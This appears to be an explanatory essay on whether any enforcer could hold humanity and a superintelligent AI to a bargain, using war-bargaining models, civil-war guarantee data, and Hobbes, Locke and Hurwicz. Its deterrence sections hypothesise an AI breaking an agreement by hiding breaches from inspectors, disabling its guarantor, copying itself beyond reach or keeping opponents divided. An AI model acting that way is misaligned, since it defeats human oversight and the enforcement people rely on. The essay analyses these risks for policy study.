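# Could Any Enforcer Outrank Both Humanity and Superintelligent AI?

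## What is an enforcer, and why might an agreement between people and AI need one?

An enforcer is anyone or anything that makes it impossible, or not worthwhile, for a party to break an agreement. Examples include a court that can empty a debtor's bank account and a safe that opens only when two people turn their keys together. Most agreements between people rely on enforcers so familiar that they go unnoticed, but an agreement between people and very capable AI systems might have none.

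Superintelligent AI means an AI system, or a population of them, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Usage varies. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "powerful AI" for systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and note that "superintelligence" generally connotes a particularly high level of performance. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers, or people in general, want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives two kinds of reason to expect misalignment. First, modern AI systems get their goals indirectly, through training, rather than having developers write them in. The reward used in training may fail to capture what the developers meant, and a goal that looked right in training can go wrong in new situations. Second, almost any goal is easier to reach with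 more power and resources, which people also want.

An agreement between people and AI matters when the AI has aims of its own, each side can still hurt the other, and both would rather settle than fight. If the AI were perfectly aligned, there would be nothing to bargain over. The terms might let AI systems keep running on their own computing power and leave people in control of their land, energy and governments.

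Some agreements need no outside help. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements that last only as long as each party thinks it is better off continuing than stopping. No third party rules on violations or sets damages, and a party that feels cheated can only end the agreement. Other agreements have a guarantor, a third party that promises to uphold the deal. The political scientist Barbara Walter built a theory of civil-war settlements around such promises. An enforcer is a guarantor strong enough to keep its promise.

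In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate what goes wrong without an enforcer. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back and get away with it, but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Both would therefore rather agree to leave each other alone than fight, but without an effective sheriff they may not reach that agreement, because neither can believe the other's promise. Repeated meetings don't help, because a self-enforcing agreement depends on the injured party's threat to stop cooperating, and a gunslinger who has been killed can't carry out that threat.

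### The bargaining model of war

Fearon's larger puzzle was why rational parties ever go to war, since the losses from fighting leave a range of deals that both should prefer. Suppose two people can split $100 if they agree on how. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

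In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models the same idea as two sides dividing a pot worth 1. Side A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Both sides therefore do at least as well as they would in war if A's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. The width of this range is *d*, the fraction that war would destroy, whatever the value of *p*.

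A side with a one-in-ten chance of winning can expect little from a peace settlement, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will be enough. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) makes this point about AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which for people could be less than they had before AI existed.

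If a deal is always there, war needs explaining, and Fearon found two explanations that he thought held up. The parties may disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Or there may be a commitment problem: a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side has no way to make the other believe it will keep its word later. (Fearon also allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide. Powell replied that the parties could draw lots for such a prize with the same odds that war would give them, and spare themselves the war, so the trouble must be that they cannot trust each other to honour the draw.)

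Goldstein applies both explanations to people and AI. He thinks they are likely to disagree about how strong each side is, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and there is no history of earlier wars to go by. Better measurement is the obvious remedy for that disagreement, while an enforcer addresses the commitment problem.

He limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power, broadly understood. The model is not interesting for a vastly stronger AI, which would not weigh the harm people could do to it, just as people don't weigh the harm ants could do before stepping on an ant-hill. This limit is better read as a statement about timing than as a reason to set the model aside when the subject is superintelligence. People can bargain while they still have some power to hurt or help the other side, which means bargaining with an AI that is about to become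 superintelligent.

### A bargain that fails because power shifts

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. To see the damage it can do, suppose people and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of four periods, with later periods counting as much as early ones. If they fight, the war destroys a fifth of the pot in every period from then on, and the winner keeps the rest. People would have a 0.7 chance of winning today but only a 0.1 chance from the second period onward.

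A war now would leave 0.8 in each of four periods, or 3.2 in total. People can expect 0.7 × 3.2 = 2.24 from fighting, and the AI can expect 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96.

Now suppose people and the AI keep the peace without an enforcer. From the second period the AI would have a 0.9 chance of winning a war, so it would get an average of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period by fighting, and it will not honour any arrangement that gives it less. That leaves people at most 0.28 in each later period. Even if the AI gives them the entire pot in the first period, their total is 1 + 3 × 0.28 = 1.84, which is less than they can expect from fighting.

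An enforced agreement could give people 0.6 in every period. They would collect 2.4 and the AI 1.6.

| Outcome over four periods | People | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 2.24 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| Best unenforced peace for people | 1.84 | 2.16 | 4 |
| Enforced share of 0.6 for people | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |

Both sides prefer the last row to the first, and they would also prefer any other deal that gave people a fixed share between 0.56 and 0.76. But the deal is worth having only if its terms hold, and from the second period the AI would gain by dropping them. The agreement gives it 0.4 a period, while a war would bring it 0.72. The AI could get even more without fighting. People would by then get only 0.08 a period from a war, so the AI could demand up to 0.92 and expect them to give in. An enforcer has to make the AI lose more from that demand than it would gain, in the periods when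 the AI is at its strongest.

Powell gives the general rule. Let *M*₁ be what the rising side could secure by fighting, *M*₂ the same for the declining side, and *B* everything there is to divide. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, bargaining fails when

*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The left side is the size of the power shift, and the right side is the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the AI could secure 0.96 by fighting today and 2.16 by fighting from the second period. That is a rise of 1.2, which is more than the 0.8 that peace saves. The unenforced peace would have been good enough if the people's later chance of winning had stayed above about 0.27.

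The two sides agree on the odds and fully understand each other's motives. Fearon writes that the declining side attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, and it may attack even if it never expects the rival to do so. His example is July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

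"War" can also be nonviolent. In Mohseni's version, it means people halting the development of more capable, more independent AI. They halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now, even if some later division would be better for both sides than halting. If the AI could bind itself in advance to a later division, people would halt only when no division was better for both sides.

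The same difficulty can arise between states. Patell and Guest find it in the case of the United States as a rising power, whose rivals are tempted to act before American AI gives it an overwhelming lead. They call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it, and they see two obstacles to this. Penalties that look heavy today may look trivial compared with what the stronger party could later take. Intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power changes those already there. The second obstacle applies fairly well to AI, since developers keep retraining and replacing their systems, so the AI that has to keep a promise may not be the one that made it.

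### How large a shift, and how fast

In the example, people's chances drop from 0.7 to 0.1 in a single step. If they fell evenly instead, from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.1, peace would be possible without an enforcer. People could receive up to 1, 0.92, 0.6 and 0.28 in the four periods, 2.8 in all, without the AI ever gaining by a fight. A slow shift can remove the reason for war, but it doesn't stop the decline. By the fourth period people receive at most 0.28, and nothing prevents their share from staying that low. So an enforcer might be wanted even where no war threatens, to keep a peaceful settlement from becoming steadily worse for the weaker side.

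Goldstein expects the shift to be both large and fast. His argument that it will be large starts from scaling laws, the regular relationship between an AI model's accuracy and the data and computing power used to train it. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and companies can profit by scaling further. He expects the shift to be fast partly because some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, which he takes as a warning of sudden jumps in power. AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, so each improvement might speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leaves the side losing power too little time to build up its strength, find allies or come to terms with its rival.

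Evidence from late 2026 bears out the rapid growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long human testers take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities were still growing exponentially in the November update.

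It is less clear whether AI is already speeding up its own development. METR also studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside, and press coverage understood it to have concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can hardly check the conclusion.

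Other results point to a slower process. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. According to Newsroom America, METR employees asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that systems can keep useful changes, and in limited settings get better at making them, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI research that needs no human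 intervention, and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The evidence therefore seems to support a large shift better than a sudden one. But none of these measurements gives the probability of winning a conflict, which the model requires as an input, and Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to convert a test score into that probability. Steady gains on tests could still produce an abrupt change in who would win, for instance if AI systems became able to keep their own hardware running without people.

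Some bargains would themselves also shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are a right for AI systems to improve themselves and an off-switch in human hands. If people allow even limited self-improvement, they let AI gain some power. If an AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes less able to resist the next demand. These are the terms that people and AI would most want to settle, but they are also the hardest to settle through promises.

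Goldstein mostly proposes ways to keep the problem from arising. He would cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit the use of AI to improve AI, which would prevent the shift in the example if the caps held. He would also make AI systems more like people, so that the two sides share the focal points, or obvious stopping places, by which human enemies limit their wars. If the caps failed, people would need an enforcer, and Mohseni points out that it would have to bind a party that may later be able to outthink it. He adds that people should build one while they still have leverage, meaning something they can withhold from the AI or a penalty they can impose on it.

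To outrank a party is to be able to defeat or overrule it however hard it resists. Must an enforcer outrank both people and the AI to hold them to their agreement? And once superintelligent AI exists, does anything outrank it?

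## Must an enforcer be at least as strong as the strongest party?

The classic argument for a strong enforcer comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He imagined two people making a deal without a government. One has to go first, for example by handing over goods or putting down a weapon, with no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes thought promises were too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger unless people feared the consequences of breaking them. Whoever goes first is therefore at an enemy's mercy, and any reasonable suspicion is enough to void the deal.

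His remedy is a common power, a ruler or assembly with authority over both parties and enough force to make them keep their agreement. Once it exists, the fear of going first is no longer reasonable, and a promise that would have been void becomes binding. People create this power by transferring all their strength to it.

They can do that because, in Hobbes's view, people are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger, so no individual is a match for everyone else together. Superintelligent AI might be stronger than all people combined, in which case they could not build a common power over it by pooling their strength.

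### Why disarming makes promises unbelievable

Civil wars are a historical test of this reasoning, because the sides negotiating an end to one have no working government above them. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that between 1940 and 1990 negotiation ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. She argues that states can keep their armies after making peace, so if one cheats, a well-defended victim is no worse off than before the treaty. The sides in a civil war have to merge into one country with one army, so each must disarm and give up its territory while no neutral police force exists to protect it. After that, it can't punish a breach or survive an attack. Each side knows the other could gain by attacking then, so neither can believe the other's promise, even if both are sincere.

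Disarming in small, matched steps does not solve the problem, because at some point a side can no longer defend itself, and its enemy need only wait for that point. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, adds that even a plan with a 95% chance of safety may be unacceptable when the other 5% means annihilation. Walter also points out that weapons are easy to buy and hide, and that a group can hand in its heavy arms, send soldiers home and still keep its best regiments on alert. Gestures of goodwill don't help much either. A gesture risky enough to be convincing, such as disarming first, is too dangerous to make, and a treacherous group could easily copy a safer one.

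A power shift could put people bargaining with an AI in a similar position even if they never disarmed. Their position would be worse in one respect, because a guarantor in a civil war has to protect the parties only until a new government and national army are in place, while the danger from a superintelligent AI has no obvious end date.

Walter's solution is an outside state whose promise to enforce the settlement is believable to the parties, which she says requires three conditions. The state must have its own interest in upholding the settlement, such as old colonial ties, investments or an alliance. It must be willing to use force, and have enough of it to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. It must also be able to show its resolve, for instance by stationing troops on borders, at weapons stores or in the camps where soldiers gather to disarm. Walter writes that "equal or greater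 force is necessary for any threat to effectively deter cheating." In her examples, the outside state is much stronger. Syria could occupy Lebanon, Ethiopia was far more powerful than Sudan, and the United States could restrain the Dominican Republic. Nothing outside an agreement with superintelligent AI would be that much stronger than the AI, so if Walter is right about the force required, such an agreement has no enforcer.

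### The record of 41 civil wars

Walter tested her theory on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She included only conflicts that caused at least a thousand battle deaths a year, involved the national government and had effective resistance from both sides. The sides negotiated seriously in 17 of the wars. She counted a settlement as successful if the combatants had drafted it together through real bargaining, and it left the opposition intact and ended the war for at least five years. She graded each outside guarantee by what the guarantor committed.

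| Outside guarantee | Wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2 |
| Weak: a public promise to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate: at least 500 soldiers | 3 | 3 |
| Strong: at least 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between guarantees and success was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The next best predictor, a military stalemate, had a correlation of 0.38. Mediation and whether the war was ethnic made little or no difference. The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, also fit the theory. The sides in those wars had no organised armies of their own, so they did not have to go through a period of disarmament.

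Comparing six out of six with two out of 35 is somewhat misleading, because in 24 of those 35 wars the sides never negotiated, so there was no treaty to guarantee. Among the 17 wars with negotiations, there were six successes out of six with a guarantee and two out of 11 without one, which is still a large difference.

Walter herself raised the objection that outsiders might offer guarantees only where peace is coming anyway, so the guarantees might not be its cause. She repeated the analysis on the 17 negotiated cases alone, and the correlation was still 0.78. She also reasoned that if guarantees were unnecessary, the combatants should have signed and carried out their treaties as soon as they had settled their grievances. They didn't, and security was usually the last and hardest issue. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had agreed on a new army and a shared government, but Britain and Canada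 declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms.

Later work has not settled whether outsiders tend to guarantee settlements in conflicts that were already likely to end. Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) found that outsiders are more likely to give guarantees if they think the warring sides want to settle, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. But it also reports an opposite finding by the political scientist Page Fortna, that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep.

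Dwyer's second criticism concerns what counts as a guarantee. In a later study of 72 civil wars, Walter counted only guarantees that an outsider had both promised and delivered. The 1997 data have a related weakness. Three African states were to send a neutral force to Chad in 1979, but it did not arrive on schedule and the war resumed. Walter listed Chad among the wars without a guarantee, yet counted the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie's bare promise to protect Sudanese rebels as a guarantee. If broken promises are not counted, guarantees will have a perfect record partly by definition.

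After 1990, guarantees no longer had a perfect record. Dwyer contrasts Angola in 1991 with Mozambique in 1992. In both countries the sides reached a comprehensive agreement and the United Nations undertook to monitor their disarmament, but peace followed only in Mozambique. Pearson, Olson Lounsbery and colleagues (2006), in *Rethinking models of civil war settlement*, used different data and a stricter test of when a war had ended, and still found that guarantors strongly predicted whether a settlement would last. The evidence that guarantees help is therefore fairly good, although they can fail.

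The evidence that a guarantor needs equal or greater force is much weaker. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* summarises Walter as finding that agreements were more likely to hold the more firmly outsiders committed troops prepared to fight. Her results cannot support that, because a promise alone worked as well as an army. Only two of the six guarantees involved a force of 10,000 or more. Walter describes a moderate force as "insufficient to pacify an aggressive attack". The moderate force in Nicaragua in 1989 consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers.

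A defender of the claim could answer that the troops on the ground were only a token force and that the parties feared the guarantor's army at home. This is plausible for most of the six cases, but less so for Nicaragua, which is missing from Walter's list of places where the guarantor overshadowed the parties. A proper test would need many treaties with guarantors weaker than the parties, and her sample contains at most one. Her statement about equal force is an assumption of her theory, which she did not set out to test.

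Walter noticed that weak guarantees tended to accompany generous terms. The Sudanese settlement of 1972, which rested on the Ethiopian emperor's promise, gave the south a regional government with its own tax revenue and half the places in the army's southern command. The Lebanese settlement of 1958 offered little beyond a cabinet split between the two sides, but 14,000 American troops backed it. The pattern comes from a handful of cases, but it makes sense, because a group that keeps some means of defending itself and has a good deal to lose if the settlement collapses needs less protection from outside.

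Walter had also softened her position by 1999, when she wrote that the success of a settlement depends on outsiders who will "verify or enforce" disarmament. A guarantor that only verifies needs good access and instruments, but doesn't have to be stronger than anyone. She still thought that early warning alone would not satisfy groups for whom one successful attack could be catastrophic.

### Where the argument is weak

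Combining Hobbes and Walter gives an argument that runs as follows.

1. If a party would gain by breaking an agreement, it will keep the agreement only if someone can stop it or make it lose more than it gains.
2. An enforcer must be able to do this to every party, including the strongest.
3. Nobody can do this to a party stronger than themselves.
4. So an enforcer must be at least as strong as the strongest party.
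5. Superintelligent AI would be stronger than people and every institution they control.
6. So once it exists, no human institution can enforce an agreement between people and AI.

Premise 1 leaves out parties that keep their word because they think they ought to. Hobbes knew of such people but thought them too rare to rely on. Premise 2 is hard to deny, since an enforcer that could restrain only the human side would in effect be working for the AI. Premise 5 may not hold at first, because an AI that is better than people at almost every task could still need them for a while to run its power stations and replace its chips. People who want a lasting agreement cannot rely on that dependence.

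Premise 3 is the weak one. A porcupine can't defeat a lion, but it can deter one from attacking. Hobbes asks for a punishment "greater than the benefit" that a party expects from its breach. Walter describes the purpose of a guarantee as ensuring that a party no longer gains more by cheating than by complying. Both compare a party's losses from a breach with its gains, so neither needs the guarantor to be as strong as the party.

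A requirement that the enforcer's strength be "equal or greater" allows for an enforcer that is not sure of winning. An enforcer exactly as strong as the AI would have about an even chance of losing a fight with it, so it would not outrank the AI. It could deter the AI only by making a fight too damaging to be worth starting.

### The deterrence condition

Let *p* be the chance that the guarantor detects a breach, and *q* the chance that, having detected it, the guarantor still can and will act. Let *H* be the harm it would then do to the party that broke the agreement, and *G* what that party would gain by the breach. If the party weighs harms and gains by their probability, the threat deters it when

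*p* × *q* × *H* > *G*.

Suppose a guarantor has a 0.9 chance of detecting a breach, a 0.5 chance of acting on it, and the ability to do harm worth 30. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 13.5. That deters a party from a breach worth 10 to that party, but not from a breach worth 100. To deter the larger breach with the same chances, the guarantor would have to threaten harm worth more than 222.

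Now take a much stronger guarantor that can do harm worth 200. It has the same chance of noticing a breach but only a 0.05 chance of responding, because it has lost interest. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 200 = 9, which does not deter even the breach worth 10. The weaker guarantor does better because the party has more reason to expect a response, so superior strength is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. Something similar happened in Laos and Vietnam, where the parties knew that outside forces did not intend to stay. Those forces left after the peace agreements of 1973, and the fighting resumed.

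The condition becomes easier to meet if the guarantor can also undo the breach. In the example so far, the party suffers the harm but keeps what it took. If the guarantor can take back the gain, the condition becomes *p* × *q* × (*H* + *G*) > *G*, and the first guarantor could deter any breach worth less than about 24.5, up from 13.5. The original condition still applies to a breach that nobody can undo, such as an AI copying itself to computers that people cannot find.

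Deterrence depends on the potential violator's own estimates of all these quantities. A guarantor that would certainly respond still won't deter a party that expects it to back down. The harm also has to be something the party minds. Destroying a data centre would seriously harm an AI that ran only there, but might matter little to an AI with copies elsewhere.

### What a stronger party can do about it

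A defender of premise 3 can accept the condition and reply that a much stronger party could lower *p* or *q*. It might disable the guarantor before breaking the agreement, which would reduce *q* to almost nothing, or it might hide the breach, which would reduce *p*. In Walter's cases, combatants with ordinary abilities could hide breaches. An American police officer who worked as a supervisor for NATO in Bosnia complained that the local police could hide anything they wanted from the inspectors. A superintelligent AI would presumably be better at hiding things, and its inspectors might not know what to look for.

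The breach might also be worth so much that no feasible harm would outweigh it. In the earlier four-period example, the AI would get 1.2 over the last three periods by keeping the agreement and up to 2.76 by breaking it. Suppose the worst a guarantor can do is act at once and leave the AI with nothing. The AI then expects (1 − *pq*) × 2.76 from a breach, so it will keep the agreement only if that is less than 1.2, which requires *pq* to be above about 0.57. The guarantor with a 0.9 chance of detection and an even chance of acting reaches only 0.45, so even a threat to take everything would not deter the AI.

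Better terms for the AI would reduce the enforcement needed, much as better terms seem to have done in Sudan. People could give the AI in that example at most 0.44 a period and still prefer the agreement to fighting at once. At that share, *p* × *q* has to exceed about 0.52. The improvement is small because the AI would still be giving up more than half of what it could take.

The defender reasons like the character Hobbes calls the fool, who asks why he should keep a promise if breaking it would gain him enough to ignore everyone else's power. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably count on such a success, that no one can survive alone, and that others will ally with a known promise-breaker only by mistake. This is a good answer to a human, who has to sleep and can't win a war single-handed, but a much weaker one to an AI that can forecast its chances well and doesn't need human allies.

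The reply shows that strength matters a great deal, but it does not rescue premise 3, because a party can be stronger than its guarantor and still lack all three abilities the reply relies on. Overwhelming military power does not help a party hide a breach from a sensor it cannot reach, or disable a guarantor whose response is already under way or spread over too many places to stop. People would have to show that *p* and *q* can stay high against a superintelligent AI, and that the terms keep *G* low. That looks possible if the AI is only somewhat ahead of people, but it may well be impossible if the AI is vastly ahead. Nobody can estimate *p* or *q* with much confidence for an opponent that can think of methods people haven't imagined.

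### Three meanings of "strong enough"

The claim that an enforcer must be strong enough runs together three thresholds, which call for very different amounts of strength.

A guarantor **able to defeat the party** outranks it. It can impose the terms regardless of what the party wants, how tempting a breach is, or how little the party fears punishment. This is the only kind of strength that works on a party no threat can deter. It requires more than the equal force Walter asks for, because a guarantor of equal strength could lose.

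A guarantor satisfies the deterrence condition if it can make a breach unprofitable. It can do this even if it would be sure to lose an all-out fight, provided the other party would come out of that fight worse off than if it had kept its word. Hobbes similarly writes that a group's numbers are sufficient for security when the enemy's advantage is not so obvious that it encourages him to attack. But this kind of strength depends on the size of the prize, so a guarantor can lose it without becoming weaker if the prize grows.

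A guarantor that cannot do serious harm itself may still help deter a breach if an attack on it, or an alarm from it, brings in others who can. Walter thought that Britain's small force in Zimbabwe worked as a military tripwire in this way. The deterrence condition still applies, but *q* is now the chance that the others respond, and *H* is the harm they can do together. If their combined response would be too weak to make the breach unprofitable, the alarm will not deter it.

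The others must also act together. Hobbes warned that when members of a multitude each follow their own judgement, they hinder one another and reduce their strength to nothing, so a few people who agree can easily subdue them. An AI that wanted to break an agreement might not need to be stronger than all its opponents combined if it could keep them arguing about whether it had broken the agreement.

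## Who would hold a stronger enforcer to its promises?

An enforcer strong enough to hold both people and a superintelligent AI to their agreement would also be strong enough to rob both. It might promise not to, but someone would have to enforce that promise. A still stronger enforcer could do so, but it would need a third to hold it to its own promise, and so on without end. Political philosophers faced this regress centuries ago, when they asked what could restrain a king.

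John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that absolute monarchy leaves subjects unprotected from the monarch. People who accept it, he wrote, take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Readers usually take this as a reply to Hobbes, although Locke's declared opponent was the royalist Robert Filmer. Locke agreed that an absolute ruler would keep the peace among his subjects, but for his own profit, as a farmer keeps his working animals from hurting one another. If the ruler himself harms them, the subjects have nobody to appeal to. They are still in the lawless condition they wanted to leave in relation to him, and he has far more power than any neighbour had.

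A farmer's protection also lasts only while the animals are worth keeping. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An enforcer that looked after people for what they produce would have the same reason to stop when machines produced it more cheaply. Locke saw another way for protection to lapse. He thought early peoples gave unlimited trust to a single good ruler, which worked until less scrupulous successors inherited the power. People who trusted an AI enforcer because of its record could make the same mistake, since its next version would inherit its powers but might not share its goals.

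Hobbes thought an unlimited ruler was unavoidable. The philosopher Jean Hampton examined his reasoning, the "regress argument", in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). If the law limits what the ruler may do, someone has to judge whether he has broken it and be able to punish him, and that person is then the real ruler. If the law limits this person too, there must be another judge. The chain can stop only at someone whom no law limits, and Hobbes believed that a country without such a person would fall into civil war. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) likens the resulting relationship between subject and sovereign to that of slave and master.

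The political scientist Barry Weingast restated the problem for economists in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). Markets need a state that can protect property and enforce contracts, but a state strong enough to do that is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth.

*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, examines whether citizens could pay a ruler not to abuse his power. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining is costless and contracts are enforceable, people will agree on whatever makes the total gain largest, regardless of who starts with the property or the power. Applied to politics, it implies that no ruler would ruin an economy to enrich himself, because the citizens could offer him a share of a healthy one. Acemoglu objects that the ruler cannot make such a contract binding, because the state enforces contracts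 and nothing outside it can make it keep its own. A ruler who keeps his power can take the payment and still plunder the economy, but if he gives up his power first, he cannot make the citizens keep paying him.

In the earlier four-period example, an enforcer that was sure to win a war could seize the 0.8 that the war leaves in each period. To make keeping its promises equally rewarding, people and the AI would have to give it 0.8 a period, leaving 0.2 for the two of them. People could expect 0.56 a period from fighting the AI at once, so they would be better off without the enforcer.

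*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment on the same obstacle. Players generally reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant redistributing political power. But nobody can bind a sovereign to its commitments the way experimenters can bind players in a laboratory.

### How societies guard their guardians

Many societies enforce their laws on their own officials fairly well, so the regress does not have to end in a stronger guardian. The economist Leonid Hurwicz tried to explain how they do this in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He began by rejecting the easy answer that well-designed rules enforce themselves.

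The easy answer relies on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Hurwicz objected that the usual calculation includes only the moves that the rules allow. In an auction, for example, it might show that no bidder gains by bidding higher or lower, but leave out the option of bribing the auctioneer. Hurwicz called the game that includes every feasible move, legal or illegal, the true game. Enforcement succeeds when, in the true game, breaking the rules is less attractive than following them.

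Hurwicz saw several ways to avoid needing an endless series of guardians. Sometimes a device is enough, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Another solution relies on "intervenors", people with the power to discipline lower guardians and the scruples to stay honest themselves. He thought such people existed, though they might be rare. Even without them, authority can run in a loop. Voters can dismiss the officials who supervise the police, while the police also guard the voters. In his simplest version, one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.

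The loop protects the treasure only if being watched keeps a guard honest, a condition that Hurwicz stated. Otherwise the three guards could share the treasure, though they are less likely to do so if each can profit by exposing the others. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed on a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. Self-interest was enough to make them act, because the operation helped their careers and protected them from blame. Self-interest isn't always enough, and Hurwicz gave the example of Prohibition, which the United States never managed to enforce.

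The economist Kaushik Basu took this reasoning further in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). He argued that a law is only ink on paper and that the police, judges and ministers who enforce it are players in the same game as everyone else. An officer will arrest a powerful offender if he expects his superiors to back him, and they will back him if they expect others to do so too. A new law changes what people expect of one another, but it can produce only behaviour that those expectations could have sustained without the law. If a president orders the army to seize the treasury, for example, his success depends on whether the soldiers expect one another to obey.

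Basu's equilibrium doesn't need another enforcer, because it is an equilibrium of the true game, which includes the illegal moves. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, suggested a related account using curb sets. A curb set is a set of choices where anyone who expects the others to stay within it does best by staying within it too. A game can have several curb sets, so shared expectations can determine which one a society settles into.

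Hampton found a similar answer in Hobbes's theory. Hobbes's subjects never give up the right to defend themselves, so they keep judging whether obedience is good for them, and the ruler stays powerful only while enough of them think it is. A government may not need one final authority. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a divided system, such as the United States, may escape the regress if definite rules govern it.

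### An enforcer that depends on nobody

Human rulers depend on other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to obey. An AI enforcer that ran its own computers, factories and weapons would not need anyone's obedience, so it would not lose power if people's expectations of one another changed. If it outranked humanity and the superintelligent AI even combined, no coalition could hold it to its promises.

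An enforcer stronger than each party separately might still be safe. Suppose, as a simplification, that allies' strengths add up. Two states of strength 10 and 8 could live under an enforcer of strength 12. It could defeat either state but not both together, so it would run a serious risk in robbing one if the other came to help.

Now suppose the parties are an AI with a strength of 100 and people with a strength of 2. The enforcer's strength must be above 100 for it to outrank the AI, and below 102 for the AI and people together to be able to defeat it. This range is very narrow, and it shrinks further as people become weaker. The AI might also prefer to join the enforcer and split what people have with it.

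To outrank a superintelligent AI, an enforcer would have to match it at strategy, hacking, weapons design and predicting an opponent. It would be another superintelligent AI, or something just as hard to understand, and people would have the same reasons to doubt its goals. Mohseni reaches this conclusion about laws meant to protect people after they have lost their leverage. Either another AI enforces those laws, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the original AI does, which is a form of alignment. As Mohseni puts it, "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer". If AI remains a tool, the question moves to the people who control it.

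Adding more enforcers doesn't help. Suppose an AI has a 0.8 chance of treating people well, and developers use the same methods to build an enforcer above it that also has a 0.8 chance. If the enforcer can overrule the AI in everything, only the enforcer's goals matter, so people's chance of good treatment is still 0.8. A third AI built the same way, with power over both, would also leave it at 0.8.

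Three guardians of equal strength could do better if any one of them could block a breach. The chance that at least one is reliable would be 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, provided their faults are independent. If a training flaw affected all three, the chance would fall back to 0.8. Giving each guardian a veto would also let one faulty guardian block things that both parties want.

### Is the enforcer easier to trust than the AI?

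A regress is vicious if each step leaves the original doubt as large as before. Moving the alignment question from the AI to an enforcer would be progress if people could answer it more easily for the enforcer.

Mohseni's model gives a reason to expect the opposite. It represents alignment as the weight, between 0 and 1, that an AI gives to people's welfare rather than to its own goal. Consider an AI that no longer needs people and that they cannot hurt. To leave them better off than they were before AI, it must give their welfare a weight of at least

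*κx* / (*κx* + *b*),

where *κ* is the AI's capability, measured by how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources, *x* is the share of resources that would make people as well off as before, and *b* is their welfare before AI.

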